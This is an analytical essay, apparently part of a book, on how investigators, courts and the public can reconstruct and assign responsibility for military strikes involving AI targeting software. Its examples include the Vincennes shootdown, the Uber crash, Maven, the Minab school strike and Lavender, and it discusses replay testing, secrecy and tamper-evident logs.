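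One incident can lead to several inquiries. Many armed forces routinely assess the results of every strike. A safety investigation looks for technical faults, a criminal investigation looks for offenders, and an administrative inquiry establishes the facts more broadly. It could find that the army never sent the dusk figures to its units, even if nobody committed a crime. Bo and colleagues want more administrative inquiries for autonomous weapons because they expect violations to result more often from a series of connected failures than from one person's plan.

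### What the Vincennes tapes settled

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, which tracked aircraft by radar and computer, had recorded its data on tape.

In the first official account, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been descending towards the ship at 7,500 feet and 520 miles an hour, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But the Aegis tapes reportedly showed it climbing at 12,000 feet and about 400 miles an hour.

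If the ship's radar had been faulty, its tapes would have been wrong too, so investigators also needed evidence from other sources. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* reported that two nearby frigates had tracked the airliner in level flight or climbing. Together, the three ships' data showed fairly conclusively what had happened.

The tapes did less to explain why the crew believed the aircraft was descending. The navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the crew had misinterpreted the data under stress. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more specific explanation. The captain asked for an update on track number 4474, which the ship's computer had first given the airliner. Someone correctly replied that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, but the computer had meanwhile matched the airliner to track 4131, which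 came from the frigate *Sides*, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet.

These explanations are compatible, since a calmer crew might have noticed the discrepancy, but they suggest different remedies. If stress was the main cause, the navy should change its training, but if the reused number was, engineers should change the software so that a captain can't ask about one aircraft and hear about another. To identify the reused number as a cause, an investigator has to compare what people said with a record of which number belonged to which aircraft at the time, and has to know the rule for reassigning numbers, which programmers had written by hand.

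A crewman wrongly reported a military identification signal from the airliner. Crowe said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the ship would have treated the aircraft as a potential threat even without this report. He added that the report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain fired, after the captain already had permission. Crowe may be right, but nobody can test this by rerunning the captain's decision with one report removed.

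### Replaying the munition's decision

Investigators can do exactly that with a frozen recognition model. A replay has four steps:

1. Preserve the weights, the threshold, the software that prepares the pictures, and the pictures themselves, before anyone installs an update. Check that the version's hash matches the one in the munition's log.
2. Run the last picture through the model unchanged. It should score 0.90 for artillery, as it did in the air. If it scores 0.62, some part of the setup is different, and further experiments are pointless until somebody finds out which.
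3. Change one feature of the picture at a time and note the score.
4. Compare the result with the test records, and run new tests if they don't settle the matter.

For the truck, the third step might produce these scores:

| Change to the picture | Score for artillery |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Brightened to midday level | 0.88 |
| Mud replaced with dry grass | 0.87 |
| Headlights removed | 0.34 |
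| A patch of field of the same size as the headlights repainted | 0.90 |

The last row is a check on the method, because a model may react to the traces that editing leaves in a picture. Editing alone makes no difference here, so the change in score comes from the headlights. With its lights off, the truck would have scored well below the threshold of 0.85, and the munition would not have reported it.

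That explains only one picture, so in the fourth step the investigator goes back to the three dusk false alarms in the technical file and finds that all three trucks had their headlights on. Testers then film 200 trucks at dusk, each with its lights on and off. The model classifies 13 of them as artillery with the lights on and two with the lights off. The investigator now knows the cause of a whole class of mistakes without having examined the model's weights. A saliency map might have pointed to the headlights sooner, but the investigator would still have had to run the same kind of test.

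An investigator who changes only one feature at a time can miss a cause when another would have the same effect. If headlights and a pipe are both present and either alone would produce a high score, removing just one changes the score little, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing features in pairs as well addresses this, but ten features make 45 pairs to test.

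The recording is also limited to what the camera captured on the path the munition flew. If the munition had not attacked the truck, it would have flown on and its camera would have recorded other things. The investigator needs a simulation to find out whether it would then have attacked the next truck, and the simulation introduces its own errors.

A replay can also make a reasonable choice look like a mistake. At a threshold of 0.95, the munition would not have attacked this truck. But it might also have missed a quarter of the guns, so the investigator should rerun the whole test set at 0.95 before criticising whoever chose 0.85.

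### What defeats a replay

Missing inputs are probably the most common obstacle. If the radio can carry only one picture in eight, the picture that pushed the score over the threshold may have been destroyed with the munition. Any picture the ground station did receive may be a compressed copy, while the model on board scored the original. Compression blurs small bright spots, so the copy could score 0.79, below the threshold, and leave the investigator wondering why the munition attacked.

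Later software updates cause a different kind of error. If the unit installs a new version the next morning and nobody keeps the old one, an engineer may run the picture through the new model, get a score of 0.41 and report that the system recognises the truck correctly. Like the answer about track 4474, this would be true but about the wrong thing, because the engineer tested the new model instead of the one running during the incident.

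Randomness usually matters less for a frozen recognition model. Some processors add long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding then changes the last digits of the total. That can't turn 0.34 into 0.90, but it could move a score of 0.850001 below a threshold of 0.85. Randomness matters more in decision-support software that uses a language model, because such models normally choose their words partly at random. Unless the log includes the random numbers, the investigator can only run the request many times and report how often the same recommendation appears.

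If a replay is impossible, testers can still drive similar trucks past a camera connected to the same software version. They would learn how often the model misclassifies such trucks as guns, but not why it misclassified the one in the incident.

### The Uber test car

The US National Transportation Safety Board had a much fuller record when it investigated the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. On 18 March 2018 an Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the board published what the car's perception system had made of her in the last seconds:

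| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving in the car's path |

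The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The board did not explain why a trained model classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but it found out how the classification errors led to the collision. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but whenever her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going.

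Other causes also lay outside the model. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed hard braking for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The human operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

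The board therefore reconstructed much of the incident without an account of the model's inner workings, though it needed detailed knowledge of the software around the model. An explanation only of why the model once classified an object as "vehicle" rather than "bicycle" would have left out nearly everything that mattered.

The munition incident is harder to reconstruct. The changing labels in Uber's log were a clue, but the munition's log may contain ten pictures in a row that all scored about 0.90. Without a replay, such a log shows little more than that the model was confident and wrong.

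The board's job was to prevent accidents, not to decide guilt. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety culture. Prosecutors separately found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Where the record puts the fault

To work out who was at fault for the truck driver's death, the investigator compares what each person knew with what they did. The same explosion can lead to quite different conclusions:

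| What the investigator finds | Who is probably at fault |
|---|---|
| The developer measured 6% at dusk but gave the reviewer only the overall 1% | Developer |
| The file contained the dusk results, but the approval set no limit on light | Reviewer |
| The approval required searches to end an hour before sunset, and the order let this one run until 19:45 | Commander |
| The screen clearly showed a civilian truck, the link worked, and the operator had seven seconds but did not abort | Operator |

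Several rows can apply to the same incident. If the approval reached the commander without its condition about sunset, the investigator also has to find out who left the condition out.

The model's score of 0.90 and the effect of the headlights are the same in every row. An explanation of the model matters most when the investigator judges the developer. If all the developer's test drivers had kept their headlights off, the tests would have missed the danger, and the investigator would ask whether a competent engineer should have thought to test with headlights on.

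To judge the operator's decision, the investigator needs the picture as it appeared on the screen, which may have been darker and blurrier than the one the camera took. Knowing the outcome makes the truck look more obvious than it was. A fairer test is to mix the recording in with the false alarms that the army uses in operator exercises and see how many operators abort. If eight out of ten trained operators also fail to abort, it is hard to blame this one, and the army should reconsider whether the abort command is an effective safeguard at dusk.

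### Proving that the state is responsible

A state is responsible when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches an international obligation. As Bo and colleagues explain, there is no general requirement to prove that anybody was at fault. Whether fault matters depends on the rule that the state broke.

The conduct of the commander and the operator is simple to attribute to the state, because the armed forces are part of it. The conduct of a private company's engineers usually can't be attributed to the state unless they acted under its instructions, direction or control, or it adopted their conduct as its own. But a state party to Additional Protocol I that fields the company's weapon without a proper legal review is itself in breach of the protocol.

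A breach is harder to prove because lawyers disagree about whether the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" covers mistakes. The United States argues that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate the law of armed conflict. Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the harm they cause, including when a weapon malfunctions.

Even on the American view, it would be odd to call the truck's destruction a malfunction, because a model that mistakes 6% of trucks for guns in dusk tests can be expected to mistake some in use.

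The investigator can avoid much of this dispute by focusing on precautions. If the commander had the dusk figures and could have launched two hours earlier without any military disadvantage, sending the munition at 19:05 was probably a failure to take a feasible precaution, whatever anyone intended. To judge proportionality, the investigator needs the traffic count that the attackers had at launch, not one from the following day.

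A responsible state must end the violation if it is continuing, promise not to repeat it where circumstances require, and make full reparation. A state may also pay without accepting that it broke the law. In 1996 the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655.

### Proving a war crime

To prove a war crime, a prosecutor must show that a particular person seriously violated the law of armed conflict and did so with the necessary state of mind.

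Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it is "wilful" and causes death or injury. The ICRC and international tribunals take "wilful" to include recklessness, meaning that the person recognised the risk and accepted it, but not negligence. The Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians doesn't require death or injury, but it does require intent, which many scholars think excludes recklessness. Practical certainty that an attack will strike civilians meets the mental requirement of both treaties.

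Error rates can help show whether a commander knew there was a serious risk of hitting a civilian or knew that hitting one was almost certain. If three munitions each attack one alarm at dusk, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one hits a truck is about 49% in the quiet area and about 99.7% in the busy area, which has 500 trucks. To establish what the commander knew, an investigator needs the dusk results, the traffic count, and proof that the commander had seen both.

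Bo and colleagues warn that opacity could make it hard to prove that an attack with an autonomous weapon caused the deaths. This seems overstated in the case of the truck, since the munition's impact killed the driver whatever the model was reacting to. Causation is a bigger problem in a case against a developer, where the prosecutor would have to link a particular design decision to the attack. The headlight experiment could help establish that link. But the developer must also have known that the work would assist a crime, and the Rome Statute requires that they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who overlooked headlights would fall far short of that standard.

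The law is unsettled on whether an operator commits a war crime by failing to stop an unlawful attack. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime by itself, but it can be evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians, as can ignoring the conditions in a weapon's manual. Some states also punish negligence under national law or through military discipline, so the investigator should record careless conduct even if it would not matter in an international court.

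### Preventing the next one

The army can suspend evening launches on the night of the incident, before anyone knows about the headlights, and lift the restriction if the cause turns out to be unrelated to dusk.

Repairing the model takes more work, and a successful replay is weak evidence that a repair has worked. Uber reran the sensor data from the Tempe crash through revised software and told the safety board that the car would now have recognised the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. But the engineers knew which accident their software had to avoid. The munition's developer could add the dead driver's truck to the training pictures and get a score of 0.12 without making other trucks any safer. Testers need to use trucks the developer hasn't seen, with headlights on and off, and repeat the daytime tests.

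Investigators should also compare incidents. Bo and colleagues report criticism that military inquiries tend to treat each incident separately and too often conclude that it was a regrettable accident. If five units each lose track of a truck, each file may contain a plausible explanation, such as a tired operator or a bad radio link, but someone who reads all five may notice that every truck had its lights on.

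## Military secrecy and outside investigation of AI-assisted strikes

People investigating a strike from outside the military chain usually can't read any of those five files. A journalist, a court or the truck driver's family starts with a crater, some metal fragments, a few witnesses and perhaps a satellite image. These are often enough to establish what hit the truck and who fired it. But only the army has the information needed to find out whether software contributed to the mistake, and it can withhold that information in layers.

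| What the army may withhold | What outsiders can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Whether AI had any part in the strike | Whether to ask about software at all |
| What the software proposed | Whether the mistake began with the machine or with a person |
| What people checked | Whether anyone had a fair chance to catch it |
| How well the system performs | Whether it was a rare accident or a mistake to expect |
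| What the army's own inquiry found | Whether the army knows the cause and has dealt with it |

An army can answer some questions about a strike and refuse others. For example, it might admit that a munition selected a truck as its target by itself but keep the weapon's error rate at dusk secret.

Outsiders in the United States recently lost a source of information on how well weapons perform. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people buying them, and for decades the office published a yearly report on how major weapons had done in realistic trials. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office cut to 46 people, and in 2026 the public reports ended. They rarely gave details as specific as a false-alarm rate at dusk, but a reporter could learn from them that a weapon had done badly in a trial, and so know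 what to ask about.

### What Maven does

Much of what the public knows about AI in American strikes concerns Maven, a decision-support system that let an army corps do with 20 people what had once taken 2,000. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, explains that the Pentagon launched the project in 2017 because its analysts couldn't keep up with the drone video it was collecting. Developers trained models to pick out objects such as vehicles, the same kind of task the loitering munition's model performs. Democracy Now! recounts that Google, an early partner, pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over.

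The current product, Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to a Pentagon official cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Manson puts the number of data feeds at about 179. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude search and summarise documents for the system. It also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests munitions, but people still approve the strikes.

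Maven has so many functions that an investigator learns very little from being told it was involved. The software may have found the target, ranked it, matched it to an aircraft, or only displayed a map on which a person had marked it.

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old and hard to use. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These percentages don't separate missed objects from false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate how often a reported target was real.

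### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guards' navy buildings and had once been part of their base. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help.

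The death toll is disputed. Iranian officials first gave figures of up to 175. On 9 April the county prosecutor lowered an official count from 168 to 156, including 120 students and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, 123 of them children. An older passage on the same page gives 152 dead, including 117 children, because the researchers had not yet found independent sources for everyone on the prosecutor's list. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* puts the toll at 165 or more.

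Outsiders worked out fairly quickly that the missiles were American. On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible for the strike. The next day the open-source research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

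On 11 March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings gave The New York Times (2026) the first account of the cause. They said officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied that data with a code labelling the school as a military target. Investigators had also examined whether AI was to blame, but officials thought this unlikely and suspected an ordinary human error.

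A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a similar account from sources. The compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had built over decades. Satellite images showed the new walls and separate entrance, but only someone who compared recent images with old ones would have noticed the change. Software can make that comparison, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for it.

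The Los Angeles Times then found that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the newspaper's report. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. Commanders can also order an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but outsiders still don't know whether anyone ordered one for Minab.

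AI came back into the story in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. A partisan newsletter, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises three failures that these officials described:

- The intelligence and satellite images were out of date.
- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.
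- Personnel under time pressure relied too much on AI. Some of them reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it didn't do.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven for rechecking the intelligence behind a target. The newsletter's headline is stronger than its text, which lists AI as one of three factors and relies on officials who spoke to reporters rather than on a published finding.

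The staff cuts matter because those teams helped commanders make sure that targets were military and draw up "no strike" lists of places such as schools (Michigan Public, 2026).

The accounts from March and September can both be true. In March, officials were addressing whether new technology had produced the error. The September claim is that people trusted software to catch an error already in the database. The remedies differ, much as they did for the *Vincennes*. If Maven had wrongly put the school on a list, engineers would need to repair Maven. If staff wrongly thought Maven checked the age of its records, someone needed to tell them it didn't, and a sentence in the manual might have been enough.

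It is difficult to choose between these accounts while the evidence consists of leaks. Even if none of the sources is lying, an intelligence officer has reason to blame the command that failed to double-check, an officer at the command has reason to blame the database, and opponents of the staff cuts have reason to stress the cuts. The full report would at least let readers compare the accounts with the records.

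The Pentagon has not released the report. Lawmakers demanded its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review (relayed in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months (relayed in Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). O'Connor wrote on 26 November, 271 days after the strike, that the findings were still unreleased. In 1988 the Pentagon published an unclassified version of the *Vincennes* inquiry 47 days after the ship shot down Flight 655.

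The public therefore has a plausible outline of what went wrong, but doesn't know whether Maven suggested or ranked the school as a target, who last looked at the entry, or how often Maven detects an outdated record.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One way around secrecy about single strikes is to look at many of them. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation that Airwars published on 18 November with the news site The Intercept, does this for Somalia. Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at an air base there to December 2017, and Airwars had been recording alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Shabibi could therefore compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, to which the last row adds a simple division:

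| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

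The change in the share of harmful strikes is weak evidence that the underlying risk changed. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 32. If the risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

A system that finds targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but so would looser rules, and the United States had loosened its rules shortly before Maven arrived. Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Comparing strikes before and after Maven arrived can't separate its effect from the effects of these changes.

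The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It also finds no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Pentagon's secrecy prevents outsiders from testing that claim.

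A researcher could do somewhat better with the existing data by comparing only the months between the change of rules and Maven's arrival with the months after Maven arrived. The rules would then be similar in both periods, but the earlier one would contain few strikes. It would help more if the Pentagon said whether Maven was used in each of the 153 later strikes. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because commanders may have turned to Maven in the harder cases, where civilians were in more danger anyway.

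Outside investigation of current strikes looks harder. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). By 3 December 2026, it had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia that year.

### The vehicle at Barisha

The Barisha case shows how long it can take outsiders to learn that AI had any part in a strike. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. A helicopter attack killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat, who told NPR, the US public radio network, the story.

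The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Manson's book revealed only in 2026 that Maven had detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack.

On this account, the model correctly detected a vehicle. An investigator would want to know how people then concluded that it was an enemy, including what label appeared on the screen, what somebody told the commander by radio, and how many seconds passed before the attack. NPR's reporters spent years on the case without knowing that a screen was involved.

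### Israel's systems in Gaza

The dispute over the software used in Gaza starts with what it is. Under the view described earlier, Lavender, which marks suspected militants, and Gospel, which marks buildings, both need a legal review. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, that a manual check of several hundred of its selections found it was correct about 90% of the time, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike.

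If those figures are right, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people wrongly. The check was small, so the number is uncertain. If it had found 30 mistakes in a sample of 300, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people. The army did not necessarily attack all of them.

The Israeli army, however, told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The army has been more open about Gospel. In November 2023 it wrote on its website that the system uses AI to produce recommendations quickly, which a human analyst then compares with their own identification.

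The officers and the army contradict each other on what the software proposed and on what people checked. They may disagree less on whether it is AI, because a program can be a database and also contain a trained model that scores each person in it. The question "Did you use AI?" therefore invites an argument about definitions, so investigators would do better to ask whether any software ranked or scored people, what happened to those above the threshold, and what the analysts had to look at before approving an attack.

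### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked as a lawyer in the White House, gives this problem its best-known name in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The inner box is the model, whose reasoning people can't readily follow. The outer box is the secrecy around national security. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a democracy, the public can't watch secret operations, so it relies on substitutes who can, such as government lawyers, inspectors, congressional committees and sometimes judges.
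2. These substitutes do their work by asking officials what they did and why, and then judging whether it was lawful and competent.
3. When a decision rests on an opaque model, the officials themselves may not know why the system recommended it.
4. So the substitutes get poorer answers, and nobody outside can make up for it.

The third step of the argument needs examining. Officials can't say why a munition gave one truck a score of 0.90, but they can say how often it mistakes trucks for guns and whether the commander saw that figure. A government lawyer with the test results can judge a good deal without knowing how the software produced the score. The argument is strongest when officials never asked for the results or a supplier refused to provide them.

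Minab and Barisha also suggest that military secrecy alone accounts for most of the difficulty in investigating strikes from outside. Nobody needs to understand a neural network to understand that a 2019 note was in the wrong computer system. But secrecy and the opacity of AI models make each other worse. A university laboratory could test an opaque commercial model by feeding it pictures, but it can't do that with a secret one. An official who wants to avoid blame can say that the AI got it wrong, knowing that nobody outside can check.

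### The case for secrecy

Armies have good reasons to hide some of this. If an enemy learns that the munition misses guns under a certain kind of net, it will soon hide its guns under that net. Published drone images reveal how sharp the cameras are and where the drones fly. An ally may share intelligence on condition that nobody else sees it, and an informant may be killed if a report shows what the army knew. Early publication can also spoil a criminal case, because witnesses may adjust their stories to match what they have read.

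These reasons apply to some layers much more than to others. Knowing what share of guns the munition misses would be valuable to gun crews. Knowing what share of trucks it mistakes for guns would be less useful to them, although they could use this to lure munitions onto decoys. Knowing whether software proposed a target in Somalia in 2018 can hardly help anyone fight the United States in 2026. An enemy also learns almost nothing from being told that nobody updated an old database entry for a building that the missiles have already destroyed.

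Officials also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell at the time whether they are doing that or protecting security. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a B-29 bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The government had argued that the aircraft was testing secret equipment. The report, which became public about half a century later, contained a good deal about poor maintenance and very little about the equipment.

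### Inspectors and parliaments

The obvious compromise is to give a few trusted people full access. An inspector with a security clearance and the munition's log and software could rerun the software on the last picture, then publish the conclusion without the picture. In June 2026 the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency announced a broad review of the Iran war (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). These officials have access that no journalist will get. But they work for the government they inspect, and the president can remove them, as Trump did with the Pentagon's previous inspector general in January 2025.

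Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that eight UN experts asked in March for an independent investigation of attacks such as the one on the school. An army is unlikely to hand its target database to foreigners, but the treaty banning chemical weapons offers a partial model. Its "managed access" rules let international inspectors enter a sensitive site while the host covers equipment, removes papers and logs off computers that have nothing to do with the inspection.

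A similar arrangement could work for a recognition model. The inspector brings 500 pictures of vehicles, and the army runs them through the model on its own computer, showing only whether each picture produced a report. The inspector also compares the version's hash with the one in the log from the day of the strike. This gives the inspector a false-alarm rate for the version used in the strike, without the army revealing the model's weights or any of its own images. The method is much less useful for a case like Minab, where the error lay in old records and in what people expected of the software.

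Parliamentary committees can demand documents and question ministers under oath, and they are harder to dismiss than an inspector. But the majority on a committee often belongs to the minister's party, and members who see classified papers can't describe them in public. Committees also depend on what the government tells them. In June 2015 a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. The defence minister gave parliament incorrect information about civilian deaths, and the public learned of the Dutch role only in 2019, from journalists.

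Deeks has suggested regulating high-risk uses of AI in national security somewhat as the United States regulates covert action. The president must approve each covert operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. Under a similar rule for AI, the committees, at least, would know early on whether it had played a part. The approach is better suited to approving a new class of weapon than individual strikes, since no president could sign 1,000 approvals in a day.

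### Publishing a minimum about every strike

Mandatory disclosure is more promising than disclosure that depends on goodwill. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties every year. The latest report leaked and then appeared online in August 2026. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepted in the report that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. The government admitted this despite having strong reasons to avoid the subject.

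The same law could require a few more facts about each strike, with a delay of perhaps a year:

- whether software detected, proposed or ranked the target
- whether a person checked the target against a second source, and when
- how old the newest intelligence was
- whether the army assessed civilian harm afterwards, and what it concluded.

Disclosing only whether AI was used would soon be uninformative, because once every headquarters uses Maven, the answer will always be yes. The third item might have helped most in Minab, because an officer who has to record that a picture is seven years old, on a form the public will eventually read, has a reason to look for a newer one.

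The last item also benefits the army. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A force that doesn't check can't know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

However, a short form is easy to fill in dishonestly. If an analyst glances at a second source for two seconds, the army can truthfully report that someone checked it. Outsiders would need an inspector to compare a sample of the forms with the full records.

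### Logs that reveal tampering

Inspectors and courts can only use records that nobody has altered. A technique called a hash chain lets them check this without seeing the contents beforehand. It uses the same kind of hash that identifies a software version. The computer calculates the hash of each new log entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash formula and hₙ is the hash of entry number n. Each hash depends on the previous one, and so on every earlier entry. Every midnight the army gives the latest hash to a body it doesn't control, such as a court registry, which can't learn anything about the operations from it.

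Suppose an officer changes the entry for 19:41 on the evening of the truck strike from "radio link working" to "radio link lost", to make it look as if the operator couldn't have aborted. Two years later, a judge orders the army to produce the log. The clerk recalculates the chain from the first entry and gets a final hash that doesn't match the one in the registry. The officer could recalculate the army's copy of the chain, but can't change the hash in the registry.

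If an entry has only a few possible values, such as "yes" or "no", anyone who has its hash and the previous hash can try each value and see which fits. The software therefore adds a long random number to each entry before calculating the hash, and keeps that number secret with the log.

The technique is cheap and protects almost everything an army wants to keep secret. But it proves only that nobody has changed the log since midnight. It doesn't stop the software from recording something false or a unit from switching the log off. Numbering every munition and requiring a log for each would at least show which logs are missing. Outsiders would still need a court or a law to get access to the logs.

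### What a court may infer from a missing record

A court that can't get the records may still be able to reach a conclusion. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines or that Albania knew about them, because the evidence was in Albania.

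The judges held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what happened there. But since that control may prevent the victim from getting direct proof, they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the strait closely, and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying and was responsible for failing to warn the ships.

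A court could reason similarly about a strike. Suppose the fragments by the road come from a munition that only one army owns, there was no gun within five kilometres, satellite images show a column of ordinary trucks, and that army's rules require a log for every launch. If the army produces no log, a judge could infer that it launched the munition and had no good reason to think the truck was a gun. For Minab, outsiders already have the missile fragments and years of satellite pictures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area at the school appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. A court could infer from this evidence that the attackers would have recognised a school if they had looked at recent images, but it could not infer what Maven displayed.

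*Corfu Channel* is less useful against secrecy itself. The court also asked Britain for naval orders, which Britain refused to produce on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges did not hold the refusal against Britain and relied instead on what the ships had done. A state that withholds its log may therefore still lose on other evidence, but a court won't necessarily count the refusal against it.

Not everyone can use the argument. A criminal court can't convict an operator just because the government withheld a log, which might have cleared the operator. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, so Iran would have to find a treaty in force between the two countries that covers the school. The truck driver's family can't bring a case there. They would have to sue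 in the attacker's own courts, where the government may be allowed to withhold the report, as the widows of the B-29 crash found.

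## Which of the four needs require a look inside the model

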